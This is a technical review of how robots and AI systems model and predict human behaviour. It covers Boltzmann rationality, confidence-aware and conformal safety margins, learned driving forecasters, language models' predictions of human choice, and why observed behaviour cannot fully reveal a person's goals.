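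The two fixed values are also extremes, which Fisac and colleagues chose to show what each kind of mistake looks like. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a moderate fixed value, such as 1, would have done nearly as well. They measured safety by the closest distance between the drone and the person and didn't count collisions. The walks were recorded, so nobody could react to the simulated drone, though the researchers also flew a real one around a person as a demonstration.

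### What the 1% limit covers

Fisac and colleagues call their plans probabilistically safe. The drone is supposed to reject any plan with more than a 1% chance of a collision, and the calculation allows for errors by both the drone and the person. Wind can push the drone off its path, so an earlier method, FaSTrack, calculates in advance the farthest it could stray. The planner then treats the drone as a box big enough to cover that error. For each moment of the plan, it adds up the predicted probabilities of all the positions where the person would be too close to the box.

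An exact figure for the whole flight would require the drone to consider every path she might take. To save time, it uses the riskiest single moment:

P(collision during the plan) ≈ max over t of P(collision at time t)

If a plan has ten moments with a 0.9% risk each, the approximation gives a total risk of 0.9%, and the drone accepts the plan. The true risk could be 0.9% if the same rare movement by the person would cause a collision at all ten moments, or as much as 9% if each collision would require a different movement. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic, but argue that the drone can still change course if a later prediction shows a higher risk.

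The claim also depends on the predictions, and β can fall only after the person has done something surprising. The method can therefore make a second surprise less dangerous, but it can do little about the first. In the walker example, the robot gave her step to the right a probability of 0.3% before she took it, so it could have been passing close by on her right at that moment and still been within the 1% limit.

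Fisac and colleagues assume that the person doesn't react to the drone. This is cautious if people tend to move out of the drone's way, as they point out, but not if the person dodges in the wrong direction.

### Five people in one room

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to more people and faster robots. Earlier versions worked through every position a person might reach. This took so long that the robots had to move slowly, and they could handle at most two people. In the 2026 version, both the goal and β can change while a person is walking, as in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, the journal article by Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues that followed the 2018 paper.

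Lu and colleagues' program instead sends out 8,192 imaginary walkers, or *particles*, from the person's current position. It draws a goal and a β for each particle from the robot's belief, then moves the particle step by step according to the Boltzmann model. The share of particles that end up in each square of the floor is the prediction. A graphics processor can move all the particles at once, so a ten-step prediction for one person takes 8 milliseconds, about 300 times faster than a simple version on an ordinary processor. The computation time matters because a person and a robot approaching each other at normal speeds can get 24 centimetres closer in a tenth of a second.

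The researchers tested a wheeled robot with up to five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. At first the predictions covered most of the free space, which made the robot too cautious. They solved this by giving fast movements almost no probability when the camera showed someone standing still. This frees up space, but it brings back the near-zero probabilities that caused the original problem, since someone standing still can suddenly start moving.

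The robot averaged 0.7 metres per second in the test with five people. The experiments had some near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and to differences between the model and real people. They also noticed that people often adjusted to the robot, which the model leaves out. They didn't compare the robot with one that used a fixed β, so the experiments show that the method is fast enough for a real room but not how much safety it adds.

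### Planning for everything a person could do

A robot can do without a model of intent by planning around the person's *forward reachable set*, which contains every position she could physically reach by a given time. The robot only needs to know where she is and how she can move, including her top speed. But the set grows quickly. Someone walking at 1 metre per second from the middle of Fisac and colleagues' room could reach any corner within 2.6 seconds. A robot that has to plan further ahead than that can't count on any part of the room being clear, so it faces the freezing robot problem again.

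Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, propose a compromise. Their robot ignores any action whose predicted probability is below a threshold, δ, and treats all the others as equally possible:

allowed actions = { u_H : P(u_H | x, b) ≥ δ }

It then computes every position the person could reach through allowed actions, updating its belief along each possible path. As δ falls towards zero, the result expands to the full reachable set. If δ is too high, the set may leave out where the person actually goes.

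In their main example, the robot knows about two goals, and the person walks straight between them to a third. The ordinary Bayesian robot gives too little probability to the middle, and in simulation it collides with her. With the threshold, the middle stays in the set because walking straight ahead is fairly likely whichever goal she has, so the robot goes around her. The researchers also demonstrated the method on a real robot with a human participant. However, the ordinary Bayesian robot had a fixed noise level, so it couldn't lose confidence in its model. The comparison is good evidence against overconfidence, but it doesn't show that the threshold works better than inferring β.

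Pandya, Wei and Liu (2023), in *Multimodal Safe Control for Human-Robot Interaction*, address the related problem of how much margin to leave for each possible goal. If two goals are equally likely and the robot guards against movement towards only one, it covers about half the probability, however wide the margin. Using the same wide margin for every goal is safe but wasteful, because a goal the robot has almost ruled out restricts it as much as a likely one. Their controller chooses a separate margin for each goal so that together the margins cover the required probability. They report that in simulation this improved safety without making the robot less efficient.

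Bansal and colleagues also calculated how long a robot needs to regain confidence. In one example, the robot starts 90% sure that a person is moving at random, when she is in fact walking almost straight. It needs 3.2 seconds to become 90% sure of the truth if she walks perfectly straight, and up to 11.2 seconds if she keeps veering off by 15 degrees. In the walker example, the robot loses its confidence after one step to the right, and the walker would then have to take seven steps left before the robot was 90% sure of β = 5 again, which is more than she needs to reach the exit. Letting old evidence fade, as Fisac and colleagues do, would shorten the recovery. It is safer to lose confidence quickly and regain it slowly than the reverse, but a robot in a busy hall may spend much of its time avoiding people who have become predictable again.

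### Reliable in some places and not in others

With a single β, a sidestep at a wet patch makes the robot doubt the walker everywhere else in the hall too. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets β depend on the state instead:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ β(s) · r(s))

The sum is over the states the person passes through, and r(s) is the reward in each. A person could then have a high β on open floor and a low one in a crowded doorway. Lerner computes β(s) from features of the state, just as inverse reinforcement learning computes rewards from them.

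β(s) and r(s) are hard to tell apart because they appear only as a product. Someone who often walks through puddles may be careless near them (a low β) or may not mind wet shoes (a small penalty), and the formula gives the same probabilities in both cases. Lerner proposes to separate the two by observing several people who share a reward function but differ in skill. A shared reward function is a reasonable assumption when an experimenter has given everyone the same task, but much less reasonable for strangers in a hall.

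Lerner planned to test the model on Overcooked recordings from 88 people but didn't manage to run the experiments. The only result is from a toy grid world, where the method recovered the parameters of simulated agents that followed the model's own formula. The general idea has better support from an earlier method, which estimates how expert each demonstrator is in each state. Lerner says it outperformed the best imitation-learning methods of the time in grid worlds, robotic manipulation and chess endgames.

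### Safety margins from past errors

*Conformal prediction* uses only the size of the robot's past errors and doesn't try to explain the person's behaviour. Suppose a robot has recorded the errors in 99 predictions of where somebody would be two seconds later. It sorts the errors from smallest to largest and finds that the 90th is 0.6 metres. If it draws a circle with a radius of 0.6 metres around its next prediction, the person will be inside the circle with a probability of at least 90%. This is true for any prediction method, although a less accurate one will need a larger circle.

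*Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) notes that the guarantee requires the data to be *exchangeable*, which means roughly that the new encounter comes from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones. A robot that collected its errors on a quiet morning can't rely on them at lunchtime. The 90% is also an average, and *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) points out that a guarantee of this kind doesn't apply to each particular scene. If one encounter in five happens in a doorway, the circle might contain the person 99% of the time on open floor but only 54% of the time in doorways, and the average would still be 90%.

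Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, deal with changing crowds by adjusting the radius, q, while the robot is moving. In simplified form, the rule is:

q′ = q + η · (miss − δ)

Here *miss* is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 if it wasn't, δ is now the share of misses that the designers accept, and η sets how fast the radius changes. With δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5 metres, every miss adds 45 centimetres to the radius and every success subtracts 5, so it settles where about one prediction in ten misses. The full method also corrects for the running total of misses and keeps a separate radius for each of the 12 time steps it predicts.

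Large circles can leave a robot without any path. Guo and colleagues' robot therefore treats the circles as penalties in its first plan, so the plan can cross them if the detour would be too long. The robot then checks the plan against the full circles. If the plan fails this check, the robot checks a short list of alternatives, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If those fail too, it brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

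The researchers simulated crowds of 4, 8 and 12 people moving in three different patterns, with ten trips for each combination. In every combination, the robot reached its goal on at least 80% of trips and collided on at most 10%. With 12 people crossing its path, it succeeded on 80% of trips, compared with 10% for each of two planners that didn't use conformal prediction. An earlier conformal planner seldom collided but was far too cautious. With 8 people walking towards the robot, that planner averaged 102 seconds per trip, compared with 39 for the new planner, and never reached the goal within the time limit.

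Ten trips per combination is a small sample. In a separate comparison with 8 people walking in all directions, Guo and colleagues' method collided on 20% of trips, twice its rate in the main test of the same situation. The pedestrians were also simulated, though the researchers did run the system on a real four-legged robot.

Their guarantee limits how often the robot comes too close to someone:

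share of steps too close ≤ δ + r + share with an untracked person + share with no certified action

The term r shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The limit applies to the long-run average, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular encounter. It is weakest in dense crowds, where people block the cameras' view of one another and the robot is most likely to run out of certified actions.

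### What a low β doesn't explain

When β falls, the robot learns that its predictions are failing but not why. *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference* (Yoon and Sankaranarayanan, 2021) gives two possible reasons why an agent takes an inefficient route: the agent isn't rational, or the observer has the wrong model of its goals. The agent may also know something that the robot doesn't.

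| Why she stepped right | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| She is looking at her phone | Give her more room, because her next steps are hard to predict |
| She wants a drinks machine that isn't on the robot's list | Add the machine to the list and go back to confident predictions |
| She has seen a wet patch | Keep predicting exit A, and avoid the patch too |

The step is the same in all three cases, so the robot ends up with the same β. If the robot only has to stay out of her way, keeping more distance is a sensible first response to any of them, as long as it doesn't move onto the wet patch. A low β is much less useful to a robot that is supposed to help her, because it indicates only that the robot should stop trusting its guess about what she wants.

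A longer list of goals removes some of the ambiguity. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan generate their list from templates, such as "visit one place and then another" or "reach one place while avoiding another", and fill in each template with every combination of places on a map. A robot with this list could recognise that she is going to exit A while avoiding the wet patch, but only if the patch is on its map.

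Other people's movements can also help. If five people in a row step aside at the same spot, a hidden obstacle is a much better explanation than five careless walkers. A robot that keeps only a β for each person will miss this, because it doesn't record where the surprises happened.

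## Predicting people with models learned from data

Every human model so far explains people's actions by assuming that they have goals and pursue them more or less well. The main rival approach learns from recordings what people tend to do next, without modeling why. The chess engines trained on human games work this way, and so does the cloned human partner in Overcooked. If most drivers misjudge a gap in the same direction, a learned model can pick up that bias without anyone having to name it or write a formula for it. But the model needs a lot of data, and it may go badly wrong in situations the data doesn't cover.

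### How a learned predictor for driving works

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published a dataset for this task in 2021, described in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. The dataset has more than 100,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each. A predictor receives one second of *tracks*, which are the positions, headings and speeds of everything moving nearby, along with a map of the lanes and crossings and the state of the traffic lights. It must predict where certain road users will be over the next eight seconds. For each road user, it can give up to six possible futures, each with a weight.

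It needs more than one because a single best guess can be absurd. Suppose half the drivers at a T-junction turn left and half turn right. A network that has to give one path with the smallest average squared error will predict the average of the two, which goes straight into the wall opposite. A common solution is for the network to produce a weighted mixture:

P(y | tracks, map) = Σ p_k · N(y; μ_k, σ_k)

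Here y is the path the driver will take, p_k is the weight of the kth future, and N is a bell curve centred on the path μ_k with a spread of σ_k. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded paths as probable as possible. The formula contains no θ and no reward function.

A popular way to score a predictor that outputs several possible paths is to measure the average distance between the real path and the closest predicted one. This ignores the probability given to each path. Suppose a driver turns right. One predictor gave the turn a probability of 5% and another gave it 50%, but each predictor's path for the turn was off by 0.8 metres on average. Both score 0.8, although a car relying on the first would have been far less prepared. Other measures account for the probability, for example by taking its natural logarithm, which is −3.0 for the first predictor and −0.7 for the second.

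### What self-driving cars represent

Waymo's published models have moved away from explicit intent. *MultiPath* (Chai, Sapp and colleagues, 2019) starts from a fixed set of typical paths, gives each a probability, and then adjusts each path's shape to the scene. The paper describes the choice among these paths as the driver's intent. This notion of intent is narrow because it covers maneuvers, such as turning left, but not the reasons behind them, such as being late for work.

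*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) represents movement as a sequence of small steps from a limited vocabulary instead of using fixed paths. It predicts the next step for several road users together, much as a language model predicts the next word. Running it many times produces many possible futures. If the network represents a driver's intentions at all, it does so internally, without labels.

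In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo researchers trained models of this general kind on 500,000 hours of driving. Each model both forecasts the motion of other road users and plans the car's own path, and performance improved predictably with more computing power. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes Waymo's system as built around one large model, part of which predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. Research papers don't establish exactly which network is running on the road, but none of these descriptions includes inferring a reward function for each driver.

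Some learned models again describe intent explicitly, now in text. EMMA, a 2024 Waymo research model built on Google's Gemini, can briefly describe the important road users in words before it plans, for example writing that a pedestrian on the pavement may be about to cross. An engineer can read and check such a sentence, which isn't possible with a weighted set of paths.

### Recorded drivers were reacting to someone else

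A car that plans around other people has to predict how they'll respond to its own actions, and even a large set of recordings can be misleading about this. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 moments when a driver could have merged. The driver behind was willing to make room in 800 of them and unwilling in the other 200. Human drivers are fairly good at telling which is which, from eye contact or from the other driver easing off the accelerator slightly, so they merged in 720 of the 800 and only 10 of the 200.

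In these recordings, the driver behind made room in 720 of 730 merges, or 99%. A network without the signs in its input will learn that merging makes people yield 99% of the time. But if the car then merges regardless of the signs, only 80% of drivers will make room. With the payoffs from the lane-change example, merging ahead appears to be worth 8.5 points when it is actually worth −12.

Recording the missing cues would help more than collecting additional recordings that lack them. MotionLM addresses a related problem by predicting step by step, so that a predicted reaction can't come before the action that causes it, but it can't supply cues that the sensors missed.

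Errors also build up, because a slightly wrong prediction makes the next one start from a situation a little unlike anything in the data. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps predicted. Carroll and colleagues saw a mild version of this in Overcooked, where their cloned players sometimes walked into each other repeatedly until the researchers added a rule that made them take a random step.

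### Goals against a black box

In 2019, Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, set the two approaches against each other in a driving simulation. A robot car starts behind a simulated human driver and does best if it gets her to move over. The goal-based car assumes that she best-responds to its plan, as in the earlier work on merging, and learns only how much weight she gives to things like making progress and keeping her distance. The black-box car trains a small neural network to predict her movements from recent history and the car's own plan. Both then plan in the same way. (A third car learned what to do by trial and error, without any human model. It needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.)

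In the first test, the other driver behaved exactly as the goal-based car assumed, and that car unsurprisingly did better than one using a black-box neural network. When the network was trained only on recordings made in advance, its car never learned to get past the other driver. When it could keep collecting data while driving, it nearly matched the goal-based car, but it needed about a hundred times as much data.

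They then changed the driver in seven ways so that the goal-based model was wrong about her.

| How the simulated driver differed | Which model did better |
|---|---|
| She had blind spots | Goal-based |
| She disliked having cars in her blind spots | Goal-based |
| She swerved if the robot angled towards her lane | Goal-based |
| She could accelerate and turn only half as hard | Goal-based |
| She cared more about distance in some directions than others | Black box, after about 900 samples |
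| She planned only one step ahead | Black box, after about 500 samples |
| She panicked and stopped if a car came close behind | Black box, by a wide margin |

The first three rows favor the goal-based model because the robot came up from behind in the same lane, so it was hardly ever in a blind spot and seldom had reason to trigger the swerve. The short-sighted driver is a better test. With 250 samples, the goal-based car had learned to change lanes and go around her, while the black-box car was still hitting her. By 2,500 samples, the black-box car had learned to push her out of the lane, which earned it more reward in an experiment that didn't reward courtesy. The goal-based car was still going around her, because no setting of its model's weights could describe someone who looks only one step ahead.

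Choudhury and colleagues also took models trained with the original driver and tested them with the altered ones. The goal-based model did better every time, even with the panicking driver. Even a wrong theory of people seems to generalize to new behavior better than a model fitted closely to one person's habits.

### The same study with a harder merge

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) replaced the task in a revised version of the paper with the same title. They had realised that when a car comes up from behind, almost any prediction leads to the right plan, because in most wrong predictions the driver also moves out of the way. In the new task, trucks block the robot's lane and the lane to its right, and the human driver is behind the robot, sometimes in the free lane on the left. The robot does best by merging ahead of the driver, which works only if she slows down.

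Both models started with data from a person driving alone. With the goal-based model, the car could already merge ahead of a human driver, because the model includes the driver's wish to avoid collisions and therefore predicts that she will react. The black-box model relied only on the data, which contained no examples of a driver reacting to another car. It predicted that she would carry on whatever the car did, so the car waited for her to pass.

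Letting the black-box car gather its own data didn't help this time. It never tried to merge ahead of her, so it never learned that she would slow down. It improved only when the researchers gave it data from a car that already had the best policy, which a real robot wouldn't have. Recordings of people merging in front of one another might be a substitute, though the problem of the missing signs would still apply.

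With the altered drivers, the black box matched the goal-based model in most cases but never outperformed it, although it had done so in the first version. This result is weaker evidence for goal-based models than it seems, because one of the altered drivers was aggressive and wanted to stay ahead of the robot, and the goal-based model wrongly predicted that she would slow down. The car therefore merged, which happened to help later, beyond the few steps that the planner looked ahead, so the error in the human model cancelled out an error in the planner. Swamy and colleagues expect that a black box with enough of the right data would generally perform better.

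Every driver in both versions was a program, and the designers chose how it departed from the theory. The findings about small amounts of data and about transfer held in both tasks, so they deserve more trust than the crossover points.

*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (October 2026) suggests that the gap between predicting well and being useful isn't limited to this simulation. The study fitted several human models to real data on highway driving and on handing over objects, then trained robots with each. Robots trained with models that more closely resembled people didn't reliably perform better. The relationship between resemblance and performance differed between the two tasks, and the ranking of the models changed with how the researchers represented the movements.

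### Working out what a spoken request means

Language models have learned from a vast amount of writing by and about people, so a robot could also use them to model people. They are most obviously useful when people speak to the robot. In *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, Wan, Wu and colleagues give the example of a woman tidying a room who asks, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" She doesn't say which object she means, but if the robot has watched her put several books in a box, it can guess that she wants the book on the sofa.

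Their system first infers which task she wants done, using her words, her earlier actions and the state of the room, and then works out how to do it. In one version, it also infers the part of her own plan that the request serves, such as getting all the books into the box.

They tested this on HandMeThat, a text-based household simulation full of ambiguous requests. A small network trained to infer the intention as an intermediate step succeeded 64.5% of the time on average. It beat networks that went straight from words to actions, and it also beat GPT-4 with prompts that guided it through the same steps. The comparison with GPT-4 is weak evidence about current language models, because GPT-4 is now old and, unlike the small network, hadn't trained on the benchmark's kind of task. The comparison with the other networks is more interesting here, because they also learned from data but didn't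 have to represent an intention.

### Language models expect people to be too rational

In 2024, Liu, Geng and colleagues asked language models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of a larger prize. They compared the predictions with people's real choices on 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people (*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, 2025).

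When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices between gambles had a correlation of 0.94 with always picking the gamble worth more on average, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and the real choices was 0.61. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were less rational but not much closer to people's choices, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed not to use the probabilities at all. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers came closer to what people had done.

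Part of the error arises because the models, after reasoning, gave the same answer every time, while people's choices varied. If 60% of people take a gamble and a model predicts that everyone will, the squared error is 0.16, which is about the average error for most of the models. A robot that used such predictions would again treat people as optimal and make no allowance for the 40% who decline the gamble.

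The same models were very good at a second task, judging how strongly a choice shows that someone likes a particular item. Taking one sweet over two others offered together is stronger evidence than taking it when there was no alternative. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. People also tend to read others as more rational than they are, as the experiments with the moving dot suggested, so the models seem to have learned how people interpret behaviour rather than how they behave. This could help a robot choose actions that people will understand, but it is a poor basis for predicting what people will do.

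### Whether newer models still do

The closest later test is a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If everybody works that out, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0. People stop reasoning this way early. In the first experiments on the game, in 1995, nobody chose 0 and only 6% chose below 10.

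In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, play against opponents described to match the groups in earlier human experiments. The models adjusted to these opponents but treated them as more sophisticated than human players do. This fits Liu and colleagues' result, although the models might also guess low because they have memorized the textbook solution. The pattern isn't universal, since Alekseenko and colleagues mention another game in which language models reason less deeply than people.

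Studies of the newest language models mostly test the models' own choices, which matter if a robot's designers use a model as a stand-in for a person. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models follow the axioms of rational choice more closely when they reason before answering, and notes that this conflicts with using them to simulate people. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard product and a premium one. Wording influenced the models' choices as much as it influences shoppers' choices. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to pick the premium product when the question presented it as a treat rather than a routine purchase.

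But they often reached that result in a different way from people, as far as theory can tell. According to the theory of human choice that Sun and colleagues used, thinking of jam as a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. In the ten models whose sensitivities to quality and price the researchers could measure, only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. A model that doesn't show both may predict today's choice correctly but get it wrong when the price changes.

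Language models also fall short in broader tests. *SimBench* (2025) compared 45 of them on 20 datasets of group behaviour and concluded that even the best had limited ability to simulate people, though larger models did better. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), which used long records of what individual users did, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the models at 44.55, well below human annotators who had the same information. None of these studies repeats the gambling test on the latest models. Some of those models may now predict people's gambles well, but the evidence so far gives a robot's designers no reason to count on it.

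### Training a language model on psychology experiments

Besides prompting a language model, researchers can also train it on choices that people actually made. Liu and colleagues note that an earlier model trained on the gambling data predicted people's choices about as well as specialised machine-learning models did. Binz, Akata and colleagues applied the same idea on a much larger scale in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They built a model called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices.

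In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants who weren't in its training data more accurately than specialised cognitive models did. It still predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task or added a third option to a choice between two. This looks like the general and accurate model that engineers have been asking cognitive scientists for.

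Critics doubt that Centaur models people. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, report that it can recall 256 digits in a memory test where people recall about seven. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) replaced the task instructions with an instruction to always give the same answer. Centaur should then have given that answer every time, but in some tasks it still predicted the original participants' choices better than the cognitive models did. It had apparently learned patterns in the answers that don't depend on understanding the task.

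A robot doesn't need a theory of the mind if its predictions are right, so the first kind of criticism matters more to psychologists than to engineers. The second should worry both, because a model that relies on patterns in someone's earlier answers may predict a person well after an hour of observation but do badly with someone new. Centaur's data also consists of choices described in text, so it doesn't cover physical interactions with robots, such as reaching for a cupboard while a robot arm moves towards it.

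## What behaviour cannot reveal about a person's goals

A robot could predict everything a person does and still be wrong about what she wants. Suppose a robot knows that a woman makes tea every morning and coffee every afternoon. At least three explanations fit her behaviour.

| What she wants | How she decides | Which drinks the robot should make |
|---|---|---|
| Tea in the morning, coffee in the afternoon | She picks what she wants most | Tea, then coffee |
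| Coffee in the morning, tea in the afternoon | She picks what she wants least | Coffee, then tea |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a habit | Either |

Nothing the woman does can rule out the middle row's explanation, that she is perfectly mistaken, even though it sounds absurd. Any given action is equally probable under all three explanations, so Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each explanation by the same number, and their relative probabilities do not change however long we watch her.

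### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function, R, and a *planner*, p, which is the decision process that turns the reward function into a policy:

p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π, like the woman with the habit. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour would not solve the problem.

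Inverse reinforcement learning also has milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward doesn't change what a person prefers, so a robot doesn't need to know the scale. If a person acts optimally, her choices in one kitchen may fit several reward functions, but a robot can narrow them down by watching her in enough different kitchens. If the robot doesn't know how she decides, more kitchens don't necessarily help, because she may be making mistakes in all of them.

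The resulting errors can be large. If a robot makes no assumption about the planner, then whatever policy it follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, which discusses the paper, contrasts uncertainty about a person's goals with scientific theories that always make identical predictions. Someone who only wants predictions can use either theory and never find out which is true. But a robot that makes a person's drinks has to choose between tea and coffee, so it matters which one the person prefers.

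### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle doesn't rule out the theory that a woman always picks what she wants least. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something.

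If a planner and reward function fit a person's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function produces her policy. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each pair in the table takes only a few more instructions than the policy, so these empty explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. For the top row, the program gives 1 point to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then picks the action with the most points.

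A realistic account of a person needs more information than the empty explanations, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large they are. For example, people offer more money for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Her policy determines what she would pay in each case, but not how much of that price is error. If the realistic account is a longer program, a robot that prefers short programs will choose the empty explanations instead.

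The last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that the same person may change her mind about it. They also point out that nobody has found a simple rule for separating goals from mistakes. The rest of the argument requires a "reasonable" programming language, since anyone could invent a language in which the true account is a single character. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't make Occam's razor work, and neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function.

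They also construct a rival to the true account that keeps all the person's biases but flips the sign of her reward function, then has her planner flip it back. This adds so little to the program that they consider the two accounts equally simple. That seems hasty, because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. If the two reversals take ten bits, the rival starts out about 1,000 times less likely. Simplicity could therefore count against a reversed account, though not against the empty ones if they really are much shorter.

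### Assumptions that people already share

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these. The Boltzmann model includes one such assumption, that better actions are more likely if β is above zero. This rules out both the perfectly mistaken woman and the one who is only following a habit.

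The extreme cases are not much of a problem for a robot's designers, because even a modest assumption rules them out. Ordinary cases are harder, because competing explanations can each describe a roughly rational person with a plausible goal. For example, the drivers who stopped at a yellow light in Kwon and colleagues' study may have overestimated a 5% risk, or they may have disliked running red lights.

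In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only a player holding the two remaining tens could beat her. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the cards, which make her the likely winner. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be relying on his confidence, which suggests that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but Alice acts sensibly on her beliefs in both cases. Evidence about how someone reaches a decision could distinguish between explanations like these.

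If an observer could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, they would know she was playing for money. But to see this, the observer would have to know which activity in her brain represented the cards. Watching her play a hand when she knew Bob's cards would be easier, although interpreting her play would also require assumptions about her.

A robot can also create misleading evidence by influencing the person it is watching. Armstrong and Mindermann mention manipulative advertising, where a system might show people an advert, see them buy the product and conclude that they like it. The purchase alone does not show whether they wanted the product or the advert overrode their judgement.

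### Good predictions from the wrong goal

Suppose someone takes the lift nine times in ten. A robot could model her as valuing the lift 2.2 points more than the stairs, which gives a 90% probability of taking the lift when β = 1. It could also model her as preferring the stairs but believing that the door to them is usually locked, which makes trying the stairs worth 2.2 points less than taking the lift. Both models predict the same actions, so they score the same on any test of predictive accuracy.

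A robot using one of these models would help her by calling the lift, while a robot using the other would tell her that the door is open. The models predict different behaviour only when something, such as a sign on the door, changes her belief without changing her goal. A model trained on millions of recorded choices may therefore predict very well without identifying anyone's goals, especially if the recordings contain few such changes.

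### Which errors a robot can tolerate

Since a robot has to assume something about how people decide, its designers need to know how wrong the assumption can be. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the human model and how people actually choose. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mismatches the standard models tolerate. They assume unlimited data, so the robot knows how often the person takes each action in each situation. Her true reward function, R*, produced this behaviour through her real decision process, g. The robot looks for a reward function, R′, that would produce the same behaviour under its own model, f:

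f(R′) = g(R*)

The result might be good enough if R′ has the same best policies as R*. A stricter requirement is that R′ also ranks all other policies in the same order.

| Human model | When R′ has the right best policies | When R′ ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann | If the best actions are always her most likely ones, and no action has probability zero | Only if the model is right except for β |

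Suppose the walker from earlier wants exit A, so her steps are worth −4 (left), −5 (straight) and −6 (right). She goes left 50% of the time, straight 10% and right 40%. A robot that assumes β = 1 correctly infers that left is best. But it also infers that right is only 0.2 points worse than left, when it is actually 2 points worse, and that straight is 1.6 points worse, when it is actually 1 point worse. If something blocks the way left, the robot will recommend going right, which is her worst option.

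The Boltzmann model's condition is fairly easy to satisfy, but some of the biases described earlier violate it. The man with the joystick pushed mostly towards the wrong cup, and most people in the tower experiment built the tower with the lower average reward. In such cases, even the inferred best policy may be wrong.

With unlimited data and no fixed scale for rewards, a wrong β does no harm. A robot that assumes β = 1 for a person whose β is 5 concludes that everything matters five times as much to her as it does, but it still puts her preferences in the right order. A wrong β matters much more when the robot has seen only one or two steps.

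### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate found that the standard models are not robust to any error in the discount factor γ or the transition function. Suppose a reward function gives a person 9,100 points for entering a lounge and takes away 10,000 when she leaves, one step later. If γ is 0.91, the later loss counts as 9,100 points when she enters, so the two cancel. A robot that assumes γ = 0.91 will therefore find that this reward function fits her behaviour as well as one in which the lounge is worth nothing. But if her γ is really 0.9, the loss counts as only 9,000 points, and this reward function makes a visit worth 100. With larger rewards and penalties, the error could be arbitrarily large, however close the two values of γ are.

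A similar example applies to the transition function. If an action has two equally likely results worth 1,000 and −1,000 points, they average to zero. If the chances are really 51% and 49%, the average is 20.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured such errors on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank every policy in the same order. They proved that an arbitrarily small error in γ or the transition function can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one, which they consider very large. A tiny error in the observed behaviour can put it almost 1 away.

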